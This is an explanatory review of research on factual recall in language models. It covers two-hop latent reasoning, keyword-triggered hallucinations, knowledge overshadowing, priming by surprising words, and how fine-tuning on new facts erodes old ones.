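Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested more directly whether the location of facts matters. They taught models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, about invented characters' marriages and the spouses' birthplaces, with 30 wordings of every question. The models could work out the birthplace of a character's spouse if they wrote down the intermediate step, but otherwise did no better than chance. In Llama, the researchers then forced the marriages into the lower layers and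 the birthplaces into higher ones, the order the calculation requires, but accuracy without the intermediate step remained at chance.

Balesni and colleagues suggest that the problem arises because the model learns the spouse's name as the answer in one fact and as the subject in the other. The hidden state that leads the model to output the name may not work as a starting point for recalling the next fact. Writing the name down solves this because the name then becomes ordinary input. They did not test this explanation, but it resembles Jang and colleagues' finding that a model may be unable to recall a fact from a hidden state unlike the one in which it learned the fact.

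### Active and inert facts

The facts in these experiments were new to the models. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, instead studied facts from pretraining and asked which ones help a model learn something else. They call a fact active if it helps and inert if the model can recall it but cannot build on it in a given task.

Their test starts from a relation the model already knows, such as the continent a place is in, and gives each answer an arbitrary new label. Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". The researchers fine-tune the model on sentences about a fictional novel in which the emblem of Paris is a crab. These sentences don't mention continents. They then ask for the emblem of Munich, which was not in the fine-tuning data. The model can answer "crab" reliably only if it uses something that Munich shares with Paris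 and other European places.

Mehri and Schütze predicted the results from the model's hidden states before fine-tuning. For each relation, they trained a linear probe to read the original answer from the hidden state at the end of the subject's name, and tested it on subjects left out of its training. Their predictor is

pre-linearity = accuracy of the probe − accuracy of always choosing the most frequent answer,

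with every answer given equal weight. They calculated this for 70 relations in each of 11 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Within each model, pre-linearity had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.92 with accuracy on the new labels, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. How well the model recalled the original relation was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74. Pre-linearity still had a correlation of at least 0.70 after the researchers controlled for recall, the numbers of answers and training subjects, and how often the subjects appear in a large collection of text.

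The models' mistakes support the same conclusion. If a model gives Munich the label for Asia, for example, its error corresponds to the original answer "Asia". The probe's three highest-ranked answers accounted for 21.5% of such errors, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled each model's wrong answers. The pretrained model's three highest-ranked answers accounted for 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling.

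The probe and the fine-tuned model have nearly the same task, which makes the high correlation less surprising. Both learn from the same training subjects to sort subjects into groups, and only the names of the groups differ. A probe could also succeed without reading a stored fact about the subject, by using clues such as the language a name seems to come from. The study shows that recall alone is an incomplete measure of what a model can do with its knowledge, and it extends Allen-Zhu and Li's finding about invented biographies to real facts in much larger models. Because the study is correlational, it does not show that making a relation more linear would make its facts active.

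### From small models and invented facts to large models

The complete failure on list entries that Jang and colleagues found probably does not carry over to large commercial models. Without the five-form stage, accuracy on the list entry was 4.0% in Pythia-1.4B, 4.8% in Llama-3.2-1B and 60.3% in Qwen2.5-1.5B. These models are similar in size, so the difference more likely comes from their pretraining. Commercial models were trained on many questions, lists and dialogues, and in Pythia even a few examples of a form improved recall of other facts. This would also explain why conversational wording made no significant difference in WikiProfile.

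Facts that appear only once or twice in the training data are a closer parallel to the biography experiments. Gemini 3 Pro has a lower rate of direct recall for rare facts, as Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation would predict. However, they also found that giving some people varied biographies made it much easier to extract facts about others who had only one. Real training data contains varied descriptions of many people and places, so the near-zero accuracy in the original experiment is a poor estimate for rare facts in a large model.

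Tests with invented facts can give a misleading picture of how well models answer two-step questions. Balesni and colleagues' failure with GPT-4o shows that a larger model does not automatically solve the problem. But when they taught Llama 3 8B one invented fact and relied on its pretraining for the other, it answered about 20% of two-step questions without written reasoning, such as who created an invented person's favourite programming language. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions about real facts, also without written reasoning. Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%. Large models can therefore combine facts from pretraining internally, though not reliably, and facts from a short round of fine-tuning seem harder to use in this way.

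The experiments on small models show that the format of a request can itself act as a cue. A colon can determine whether the model names the right capital of X, even though it contains no information about which city that is. A developer who fine-tunes a model on new facts and tests them only in the training wording may therefore overestimate how many of those facts users can retrieve. The experiments measure correct answers to chosen requests, not how often models hallucinate in ordinary use, so it is unknown how many of current models' false statements come from an unfamiliar request format.

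## Experiments on keywords: how single words pull up the wrong fact

Most words in a request carry information about the answer, but sometimes they point to the wrong one. Experiments show that such words shift which fact a model selects. When researchers keep certain words of a prompt and replace the rest, the model often gives the same false answer. A model fine-tuned on many examples of one fact and few of a similar one tends to give the more common answer to both questions. Training on a single text can also make a model more likely to produce one of that text's words when prompted about other things. Researchers can mostly only infer how keywords influence the everyday errors of commercial models, because the training data is secret.

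### Finding the words behind a false answer

Olmo-7B, an open model with public training text, can make a typical error of this kind when a prompt describes a successful singer born in New York and gives the first letters of his name, "El". Elvis Crespo would fit, but the model may continue with "Elton John", who was not born there. This becomes more likely if the prompt adds that the singer never watched *The Lion King*. Elton John composed music for that film, and the word "never" does not cancel the association.

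Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, explain such errors by subsequence associations. A subsequence is a group of tokens that occur in the prompt in a given order, though not necessarily side by side. The association between a subsequence s and an output o is

Ψ(o, s) = log [P(o appears in the output, given that s is in the prompt) / P(o appears in the output)].

If "Elton John" appeared in 1% of all outputs but in 8% of outputs after prompts containing "Lion King", Ψ would be log 8, or about 2.1. If the subsequences of a prompt acted independently, the log-probability of an output would be its log-probability across all prompts plus the sum of its Ψ values. A false answer would be more likely than the right one whenever its total was higher. The contributions of attention heads and feed-forward layers to an answer's score add up in a similar way. Words in real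 prompts depend on each other, as "Lion" and "King" do, so the sum is more useful for thinking about errors than for predicting them.

To find the trigger of a false answer, Sun and colleagues made 512 versions of the prompt, replacing random tokens with similar ones, such as "Raymond" with "Robert". They estimated Ψ for each token and kept the 20 with the strongest association. They then extended these one token at a time, keeping the best 20 at each step.

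The researchers tested each trigger in new prompts. The trigger was half as long as the original prompt, and they filled the other positions with random tokens, with words from other language models, or with sentences that ChatGPT wrote around the trigger. The success rate, meaning the share of new prompts for which the model repeated the same false string, averaged 46.5% for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and 42.5% for Olmo-7B over seven types of question. Triggers found with existing methods, which score how much each token matters within the original prompt, reached at most 19.8% for the Llama model and 27.5% for Olmo-7B.

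The averages combine very different results. In the Llama model, the method's success rate was 86.8% on a set of numerical questions, but the other methods also reached at least 54% there, probably because few answers are possible. On biographies it was only 29%, but this is better evidence for the method, because no other method got above 5% and a particular false detail about a person rarely recurs by chance.

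When the researchers gave GPT-4o a link to a scientific paper and asked for a summary, it described a different, very famous paper, "Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization". Ten pieces of the link triggered this error. GPT-4o still named the Adam paper when the prompt combined a similar link with a sentence about a cat jumping over the moon, or with random words in several scripts.

Because Olmo's training text is public, the researchers could measure the share of documents containing a trigger that also contain the false answer. This share had a correlation of 0.72 with the success rate, so false associations probably come from words that occur together in training. The correlation may overstate the trigger's role, though, because a very common answer would score high on both measures whatever the trigger was.

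These experiments show that parts of a prompt, usually combinations of words, can trigger a false answer, but they do not show that the model had stored the right one. GPT-4o may never have learned which paper belongs to that link. If so, it guessed from the familiar pieces of the link. Sun and colleagues allow for this, since in their account hallucinations also occur when nothing in the prompt is strongly associated with either the true or the false answer.

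### Names that help even after "ignore"

The *Lion King* example suggests that a name can act as a cue regardless of what the sentence around it means. In *When Less Memory Helps*, Park and Yang (2026) tested this idea in recurrent models, which, unlike transformers, compress everything they have read into a memory of fixed size. Each prompt began with a cue indicating whom to remember or ignore, followed by a list of short fictional biographies and a question about one person. The answer was always in the prompt, so the task tests memory of the prompt, not of facts in the weights.

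In a 13.3-billion-parameter version of RWKV-7, the cue "remember A" raised accuracy on questions about A by 46 percentage points, and "ignore A" raised it by 35. If the model used the meaning of the cue, "ignore A" would have lowered accuracy. Cues helped only if they repeated exact text from the biography, such as the full name. The person's initials or decade of birth made no difference. Cues had little effect on most of the other recurrent models.

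Park and Yang then fine-tuned several models on 12,000 examples. With 128 biographies in the prompt, "ignore A" still raised accuracy on questions about A by 58 points in Gated DeltaNet, 42 in DeltaNet and 9 in RWKV-7. RWKV-7 learned to use initials to some extent, so its matching was no longer purely literal.

The fine-tuning examples may explain part of this, because they included "ignore B" before questions about someone else, but never "ignore A" before a question about A. Remembering a person it had been told to ignore could therefore use up some of a model's memory, but never led directly to a wrong answer. Here the repeated name helped the model find the right answer, while elsewhere in this section "Lion King" led Olmo to a wrong one. In both cases, the words had their effect despite an instruction or a negation that should have cancelled it.

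### How common facts overshadow rare ones

Models can also ignore other conditions in a request. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, asked Olmo-7B for outstanding female AI scientists. Its list included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. When they asked who was not a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, the model brought up Albert Einstein. Each answer satisfies one part of the request and violates another, which the researchers call overshadowing. In their examples, the violated condition was rarer in the training text than its alternative.

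A few examples cannot show that rarity caused the errors, so Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented facts whose frequency they controlled. Each set contains a common and a rare group of facts that share part of their wording. One set from their later work asks where various events took place. The answer is "Dubai" for five events and "Istanbul" for a sixth. If the model answers "Dubai" for the sixth event as well, the common answer has overshadowed the rare one. The measure is the relative hallucination rate,

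R = P(common answer | rare prompt) / P(common answer | common prompt).

The denominator adjusts for how well the model learned the common facts. If the model answers "Dubai" for 90% of the Dubai events and 45% of the Istanbul events, R is 50%. The table gives the rates, in per cent, for Llama-2-7B on four tasks as the ratio of common to rare examples increases.

| Task | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
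|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time of an event | 45.7 | 50.4 | 58.8 | 70.5 |
| Location of an event | 51.2 | 59.4 | 67.8 | 74.4 |
| Gender of a person | 57.8 | 60.3 | 63.2 | 68.2 |
| Questions with "not" | 72.7 | 76.8 | 81.5 | 83.0 |

Because the researchers set the ratios themselves, the table is good evidence that imbalance in the training data increases this kind of error. It is weaker evidence that the model stored the right fact but selected another. A model that never learned about the Istanbul event would also be likely to answer "Dubai", and R does not distinguish the two cases. The model must have stored some of the rare facts, since a decoding method that gives more weight to the neglected words recovers some of them.

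### A law for predicting overshadowing

In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how often this happens. They trained models from scratch on sequences of random tokens, which allowed them to vary one quantity at a time. The quantities were the model's size S, measured in parameters, the relative popularity P and the relative length L:

P = number of common examples / number of rare examples

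L = (shared tokens + distinguishing tokens) / distinguishing tokens.

Their example for L is the prompt "A famous singer in North Korea is", which a model completed with "Kim Jong Un". The distinguishing word is "singer", since the other six would also fit a prompt about a famous politician. Counting each word as one token, L = (6 + 1) / 1 = 7. If the prompt used four tokens to specify the kind of person, L would be (6 + 4) / 4 = 2.5, and the law would predict fewer errors.

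The relative hallucination rate rose in proportion to the logarithm of each quantity:

R = α log(P / P₀), R = β log(L / L₀), R = γ log(S / S₀),

where α, β, γ, P₀, L₀ and S₀ are constants that the researchers fitted to the results. Each equation applies while the other two quantities stay fixed. On a logarithmic scale, every doubling has the same effect, so going from 5 to 10 common examples per rare one should add as much to R as going from 50 to 100.

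The researchers then used these fits, which were derived from random tokens, to predict error rates for models they fine-tuned on ordinary language. The tasks covered times, locations, gender, negation, arithmetic, logic and altered proverbs, and the models had between 160 million and 13 billion parameters. The average relative error was 8.0%, so if the true rate was 50%, a typical prediction was off by about four percentage points.

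The law can hold only over a limited range, because a logarithm grows without bound and the error rate can't exceed 100%. The group's earlier results also fit the law only roughly. In the table above, doubling the ratio from 25:1 to 50:1 added 8.4 points on the time task, and doubling it again to 100:1 added 11.7. On questions with "not", the same two steps added 4.7 and 1.5 points. In an earlier experiment with random tokens, the error rate for a Pythia model with a billion parameters rose from 38.9% at 10:1 to 80.3% at 25:1, then levelled off near 100%.

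The effect of model size is the least certain finding. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress information more, and so merge rare facts into common ones. But within the Pythia family, the average rate in the earlier random-token experiment was 77.3% for the smallest model and 82.1% for one about 18 times as large, and it barely changed up to 1.4 billion parameters. Comparisons between families can't isolate the effect of size, because the models also differ in design and training. Even if the trend is real, it concerns rare facts that resemble common ones, so it does not contradict the better recall of larger Gemma models in WikiProfile.

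It is also unclear whether length itself matters. Jang and colleagues found that an unrelated passage of 30 tokens before a request made almost no difference to recall. The shared words may therefore matter because they occurred with the common answer in training, so more of them provide more evidence for it. An example from GPT-4o fits this reading. When the researchers asked about a dead cat in Schrödinger's box, the model gave a 0% chance that the cat was alive. When they described the box and its contents at greater length, again with a dead cat, they also added words from the famous thought experiment, and the model gave that experiment's usual answer of 50%.

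### Familiar associations against a stated condition

The fine-tuning experiments don't show whether a model still errs when it knows the rarer fact. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this more directly in commercial models, none of which is still current. They wrote 2,925 descriptions, each fitting two similar scientists except for one decisive fact. The model had to choose between the two names without searching the web. The researchers used separate questions to check whether it knew the relevant fact about each scientist. In another condition, they put profiles of both scientists in the prompt.

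The table shows the percentage of errors with names only and with profiles. The last column shows the percentage of names-only errors for which the model had answered both separate questions correctly.

| Model | Names only | With profiles | Errors with both facts known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9 | 0.2 | 60.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2 | 0.0 | 36.3 |
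| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2 | 3.4 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6 | 0.0 | 45.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.5 | 0.0 | 78.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 3.1 | 0.0 | 80.4 |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.8 | 0.0 | 57.6 |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.3 | 0.0 | 53.0 |

With low thinking, Claude chose the wrong scientist in 699 cases, and in 424 of them it answered the separate questions about both facts correctly. Missing knowledge does not explain those 424 errors, though it makes a wrong choice more likely. Claude's error rate was 19% when it answered both separate questions correctly and 40% when it did not. The share in the last column may be somewhat too high because each test counted only one answer per question. A model whose answers vary can get the separate questions right and the choice wrong by chance. Gemini's low error rates are hard to compare with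 the others because a Gemini model helped write the questions.

Hu and colleagues argue that a familiar association between a scientist and, say, an institution or award outweighs the decisive fact. Their results do not fit the simplest version of this idea, that models pick the more famous name, because all the models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. With high thinking, GPT-5.2's error rate was 8.2% in those cases and 13.5% in the rest.

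The errors almost disappear when the models can see both profiles, which points to a different explanation. The description and the decisive condition are unchanged, so if familiar words in the description overrode the condition, they should sometimes still do so. The models may instead fail to recall the decisive fact while they compare two people, although they recall it when a question asks for it directly. That would be a failure of recall like those in WikiProfile, and it could happen without a keyword pulling the model towards the wrong name. Hu and colleagues did not look inside the models or measure how often the associations occur in the models' training data, so their experiment does not show which explanation is correct.

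Their second test has 500 questions about everyday choices, each containing the information that decides the answer. The questions are modelled on a well-known puzzle: a car wash is 50 metres away, so should you walk or drive? Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. The phrase "50 metres" appears with walking in many other texts. In another question, the payroll department scans receipts while a toll agency requires the original, and the user asks what to submit to payroll. One model chose the original receipt instead of a copy.

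DeepSeek made errors on 36.4% of these questions, Claude on 16.2%, GPT on 8.8% and Gemini on 3.6%. These errors are harder to explain by a profile or a missing fact, so they are stronger evidence for the idea of a tempting cue than the errors on the questions about scientists. But the researchers wrote the questions to contain such cues, and we can't tell from the error rates alone how the models would do on equally awkward questions without them. The questions also test practical reasoning more than factual recall.

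### One new word that spreads to other prompts

So far the keyword has been part of the prompt. A model can also pick up a word from training texts and then give it as an answer where it does not belong, which researchers call priming. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) studied this in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, using 1,320 short texts built around 12 keywords. The keywords were three colours, three places, three jobs and three foods, such as "vermilion", "Tajikistan", "electrician" and "haggis". Each appeared in 110 texts, which ranged from true statements to absurd stories and randomly shuffled words.

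One text contains odd claims about hurricanes, along with the claim that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After researchers trained a model on this text, it began describing sand, human skin and polluted water as vermilion in response to unrelated prompts about colour. In one completion, it wrote that polluted water is often a muddy brown "but it can also be vermilion".

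They measured the change with a priming score:

priming score = average over the test prompts of P(keyword after training) / P(keyword before training).

A score of 1 means no change on average. Because scores are ratios, a word can have a high score and still be unlikely. If the probability of "vermilion" rises from 0.00001 to 0.001, the ratio is 100, but the model still produces the word only once in a thousand attempts. Sun and colleagues therefore also let a model write freely and found that the keywords did appear more often. In some cases, the new word replaced an answer that had been highly probable before.

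Each text had its own training run, in which it took one of the eight places in each of 20 to 40 consecutive batches of ordinary training data. Showing a text only three times, 20 batches apart, was enough to produce the same pattern.

Before training, the probability the model gave the keyword at its place in the text predicted how much priming the text would cause better than the seven other predictors tested. When this probability was below about one in a thousand, making the word a surprise, training usually caused priming. When it was higher, there was very little. The threshold was similar across all 12 keywords and three model families (PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama). Priming fell when the researchers reworded the texts to make the keyword less surprising, which suggests that surprise is a cause of priming. The new wording also introduced related terms, such as "red-orange" before "vermilion",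 which may have contributed to the drop.

Priming mostly stayed within a theme. After training on a text about vermilion, the model produced the word much less often in response to prompts about countries or jobs than to prompts about colours, though still more often than before training. Training seems to raise the score of "vermilion" wherever a colour is expected, not only after the sentence about joy. The relationship between priming and surprise was also much weaker when the researchers put the text in the prompt instead of training on it, so the two ways of introducing a word have different effects.

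The cause of priming remains unknown. One natural explanation is that a surprising word needs a larger change to the weights, because its probability must rise from perhaps one in 100,000 to nearly 1, and that this change also affects the model's responses to other prompts. Priming did increase along with memorisation of the text over the first five training steps in PaLM 2, but not in Llama or Gemma.

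Many of the test prompts, such as "The color of the sand typically is", also have several acceptable answers. A model that completes this one with "vermilion" has clearly changed what it selects, but it hasn't necessarily lost a fact. Testing for lost facts requires questions that have only one right answer and that the model answered correctly before training.

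## Experiments on new facts: how learning them damages old ones

Fine-tuning a model on facts it does not store can make it lose facts it could recall before, or make it more likely to guess when it lacks the answer. Suppose developers fine-tune a model on the locations of many obscure towns. If the model used to place Milan in Italy and now places it in Greece, it has lost a fact. If it confidently places a village in Greece although its training data never mentioned that village, it has guessed. These errors can have different causes and need different tests, though debates about fine-tuning often treat them as one problem.

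Kazemi, Mittal and Ramachandran (2023) found in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction from Language Models* that fine-tuning on some facts can help a model answer questions about others, but that beyond a certain point it does more harm than good.

### Sorting facts by how well a model knows them

To count lost facts, researchers must first find out which facts the model could recall before fine-tuning. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) introduced a widely used method for this, SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge). They asked the model each question ten times, each time after a different set of four worked examples. For each set, they recorded the model's top answer and 16 randomly sampled answers. The last column of the table gives each category's share of the facts in EntityQuestions.

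| Category | Rule | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | The top answer is always correct | Who founded Science of Mind? | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | The top answer is sometimes correct | What is the capital of Toledo District? | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | The top answer is never correct, but a random draw sometimes is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer is correct | Where is Benedict located? | 36% |

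The model was PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model that is now several years old. It might store some "Unknown" facts that these prompts do not retrieve. But after fine-tuning on other facts, it still answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly, so the category is a good guide to what the model can recall. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) describes several later methods that build on such tests to teach models to decline to answer.

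### Slow learning and late damage

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 6,142 questions in each run and varied the share of Unknown facts between runs. The test questions concerned different people, places and works, so the model had to answer them from what it already stored. The researchers stopped some runs when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes over the data. They continued others for 50 passes, by which time the model had learned every training answer.

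The model learned Unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. At the early stopping point it had learned most of the known answers but few of the Unknown ones, and removing the Unknown facts from the training data made almost no difference to test accuracy. After 50 passes, removing them made a large difference, which grew with their share of the data. The damage therefore comes from learning the new facts, and merely including them in a short training run does little harm. A simple formula described test accuracy well:

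accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U,

where K and U are the known and Unknown facts that the model has learned, each as a fraction of the whole training set. If half the training set is Unknown, learning all of it lowers the predicted accuracy by about four percentage points.

That figure understates the damage to known facts because a third of the test questions were Unknown, and the model answered almost none of those correctly to begin with. The next table shows percentage accuracy on well-known and partly known test facts for models trained on a single category.

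| Training facts | HighlyKnown, early stop | HighlyKnown, 50 passes | MaybeKnown, early stop | MaybeKnown, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 98.7 | 98.4 | 60.1 | 58.8 |
| MaybeKnown | 98.4 | 97.5 | 69.9 | 68.2 |
| WeaklyKnown | 95.0 | 73.5 | 59.2 | 55.8 |
| Unknown | 95.6 | 55.8 | 52.9 | 36.6 |

When the training data contained only Unknown facts, long training lowered the model's score by about 40 points on the facts it had known best. MaybeKnown facts were the best to train on, ahead of the best-known facts. They improved recall of other partly known facts and did very little damage to the rest.

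The harm also spread to seven relations absent from the training data. For example, learning where obscure places are could worsen answers about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model probably learns a general habit of giving answers its knowledge does not support. But the penalty for learning Unknown facts was about a third as large on these relations (3.0 in the formula instead of 8.3). The 12 relations in the training data also covered people, places and creative works, so the spread could come from similarities between the new names and the old ones.

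Other experiments also found that fine-tuning on more data can make recall worse. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, tested five Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. Those fine-tuned on 1,920 examples answered factual questions up to 14% worse than those fine-tuned on 240. Performance also varied by more than 12% depending on how well the model already knew the training facts.

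### The loss without new facts

Kaplan and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026, mainly with Qwen 2.5-1.5B. They trained the model on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts and tested it on HighlyKnown facts left out of training. Accuracy on these facts peaked at 93% in the first pass or two, while the model was learning the question format. It then fell to 78% as the model learned the Unknown facts, and levelled off once it had learned them. When the researchers trained the model only on known facts, accuracy ended at 96%. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern, losing 11 to 12 points compared with known-only training.

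Accuracy fell more on facts that the model recalled less reliably. On held-out MaybeKnown facts, it fell from about 64% to 43% in the small Qwen model. On WeaklyKnown facts, however, it fell from about 16% to 4 or 5% with known-only training, but only to about 14% when the training data included Unknown facts. Leaving out new facts therefore protects what a model knows well, but it can make weakly stored facts even harder to recall.

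*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) used real biomedical facts, tracking 43 links between terms for gene functions and their code numbers. The model knew all 43 before fine-tuning. It lost links that were absent from the training data faster than those included in it. Neither the popularity of a term nor the model's latent knowledge of it predicted which links the model would lose, but 43 facts are too few to rule out such an effect.

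The losses may be smaller with ordinary training data. Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and responses. After five passes, accuracy on held-out facts was 7.4 points below its peak but only 2.6 points below its starting level. The test had 229 questions, so the drop from the starting level is about six answers.

### Invented cities and random identifiers

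Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations for the forgetting. Under the behavioural explanation, every training example rewards the model for answering, so it learns to answer regardless of what it knows. Under the capacity explanation, the model has limited room for facts, and new ones displace old ones. Under the interference explanation, learning a new fact changes the weights that other facts depend on, and the facts most at risk are about subjects that the model represents similarly to the new fact's subject.

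These explanations predict different patterns of damage. Kaplan and colleagues argue that if the behavioural explanation is right, new facts should do about the same damage whatever their subjects are called. If capacity is the problem, the damage should be widespread and grow with the number of new facts. If interference is the problem, the damage should mainly affect facts about similar subjects.

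To test these predictions, the researchers taught models invented facts that all answered the question "Which country is X located in?" X was either a name built from pieces of real place names (such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena) or a random identifier (such as "Loc_fcfb46ee"). The researchers assigned each name or identifier a real country at random and trained the models the same way in both conditions. The models learned all the new facts in both cases.

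Learning a million facts about name-like cities lowered accuracy on held-out real places by 39 points. Learning facts about random identifiers lowered it by 0 to 4 points, whether there were a thousand identifiers or a million. Replacing the real countries used as answers with invented ones or random codes made little difference. Name-like cities still lowered accuracy by 38 to 41 points, and identifiers by about 4.

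A lack of capacity does not easily explain this result, since the model had to store a million answers in both conditions. The result also contradicts the idea that all unknown facts, when learned, make a model forget known ones to a similar degree.

Kaplan and colleagues then created two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two tokens of each name-like city with pieces of random identifiers. The table shows the results for 10,000 new facts. Similarity is the average cosine similarity between the hidden states for the new names and those for real cities, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The third column gives the average probability, according to a linear probe, that the name is a city. The researchers took both measurements before fine-tuning.

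| New names | Similarity to real cities | Probability of being a city | Points lost on real places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 0.29 | 2.1 |
| Two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 0.50 | 3.8 |
| One token replaced | 0.64 | 0.62 | 7.2 |
| Name-like cities | 0.71 | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The model forgot more when its representations of the new names were more similar to those of real cities. Learning name-like cities also changed how the model represented real cities. The researchers measured the cosine distance between the hidden state at the end of each held-out name, at layer 14 of 28, and the same state before fine-tuning. In the first pass, this distance rose to about 0.05 for both kinds of new fact, probably because the model was learning the question format. The distance stayed there during training on identifiers but rose to about 0.11 during training on name-like cities. Self-distillation,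 which prevents most of the forgetting, also kept the distance near 0.05.

Together these results are strong evidence that interference causes much of the forgetting. However, besides being less similar to real city names, the identifiers all start with "Loc_", so the model could learn to treat them as a separate class of input. The intermediate names make this less likely to be the whole explanation, although they also look more artificial as they become less similar to city names. The random countries may also exaggerate the damage. Places with Italian-looking names are usually in Italy, so a million invented examples that break this pattern could do more harm than true facts would.

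### A faster collapse in a small model

In these experiments, the damage grew as the model learned the new facts. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues found a much faster loss in *How do language models learn facts?* (2025). They trained a model with 44 million parameters from scratch on biographies of 64,000 invented people, similar to those of Allen-Zhu and Li, and then fine-tuned it on biographies of new people. Within a few hundred training steps, its performance on the original people collapsed, although it had learned very little about the new ones. The collapse was worse when fine-tuning included more new people.

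Mixing biographies of the original people into the fine-tuning data reduced the final loss but did not prevent the initial drop, so the known facts in the other studies' training data are probably not the only reason their models forgot more slowly. Fine-tuning on people who appeared rarely in the original training did not cause a rapid drop, and it raised accuracy on those people from about 50% to nearly 70%.

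Zucchet and colleagues found that fine-tuning barely changed the attention patterns that carry information from a person's name to the answer. They then trained a tiny network with no attention layers to link 8,192 random keys to values. When they added new pairs, the network showed the same rapid forgetting, which suggests that new associations corrupt old ones in the feed-forward layers. Kaplan and colleagues found that training only the feed-forward layers caused as much forgetting as training the whole model, which supports this explanation.

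The 8,192 random keys in this tiny network had to overlap, because each was a list of only 64 numbers and at most 64 such lists can be perpendicular to one another. The result therefore doesn't contradict the one for random identifiers, which did little damage.

A model may still store facts that it can no longer recall. Some knowledge of the original people survived the collapse, and performance on them sometimes improved again without further training on their biographies, which suggests that part of the loss was a failure of recall. Gekhman and colleagues count a fact as lost whether the model has erased it or only fails to produce it, and Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that interference may damage recall without erasing the fact.

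### Learning to neglect the subject

Fine-tuning can also make recall worse even when every training fact is true and already appeared in pretraining. In *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) give the example of a question about someone's occupation, which a model can answer by recalling a fact about that person or by giving a common occupation such as "actor". If the model stores the fact only weakly, giving a common occupation may reduce the training error more easily. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to rely on the type of question and ignore the person it is about.

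Ghosal and colleagues proved that this can happen in a transformer with one attention layer, which divides its attention between a subject token and a question token. They define the salience S of a fact as the score that the subject alone gives to the right answer. The model answers incorrectly if

attention to the subject ≤ d / S,

where d is a constant. When attention to subjects falls, the weakly stored facts (those with low S) are therefore the first to fail, even though the weights that store them have not changed.

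A training step shifts the model's attention towards whichever token, the subject or the question, does more to correct its current error. When that is the question token, the model attends less to every subject that appears with the same question, so training on an obscure actor's occupation can make a scientist's occupation harder to recall. Training on well-known facts shifts attention back towards the subject.

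Ghosal and colleagues tested the idea in Llama-7B with questions about countries, sports and occupations. Every training answer was "USA", "soccer" or "actor", and the two training sets differed only in how popular their subjects were. The test questions had other answers. Models trained on popular subjects answered 44.5% of them correctly, while those trained on obscure subjects answered 37.4% and attended less to the subject. The two did about equally well on the most popular fifth of the test subjects, and the gap came from the less popular ones.

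Every training question of a given type had the same answer, so a model could learn the answers without using the subject. This makes the model more likely to neglect the subject than it would be with ordinary data. But the effect also appeared on broader sets of questions, where training on the better-known half of the facts gave accuracy 4 to 7% higher than training on the lesser-known half. A random half did almost as well as the better-known half, so a moderate number of well-known facts seems to prevent most of the harm. Even in the controlled test, training on obscure facts raised accuracy above the 20.1% the model scored before fine-tuning, though by less than training on well-known facts did.

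In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), Dang, Hu and colleagues found similar neglect when models learned entirely new facts. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a main subject of study. They first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on biographies of 2,000 of these people, then fine-tuned it on questions about the four attributes. For one attribute, all the questions concerned the 1,000 people the model had not seen.

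Accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for familiar people whom the researchers had kept out of fine-tuning. Accuracy on the other attributes and on real facts from EntityQuestions also fell, though by less. As the share of new facts increased, the middle and later layers attended less to the name in the question.

A few new facts did little harm as long as the model also trained on known facts about the same attribute. When Dang and colleagues removed those known facts, even a small number of new ones caused severe harm. They conclude that the most harmful training data is a type of fact in which every example is new to the model. Their comparison does not fully isolate this cause, because removing the known facts also left fewer training questions of that type.

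To test whether changes in attention cause the errors, the researchers added a penalty that kept the attention layers' outputs close to their values before fine-tuning. This reduced errors on the affected attribute and on real facts. But on the real facts, attention to the names fell further than it had without the penalty, so reduced attention to names can't fully explain the errors.

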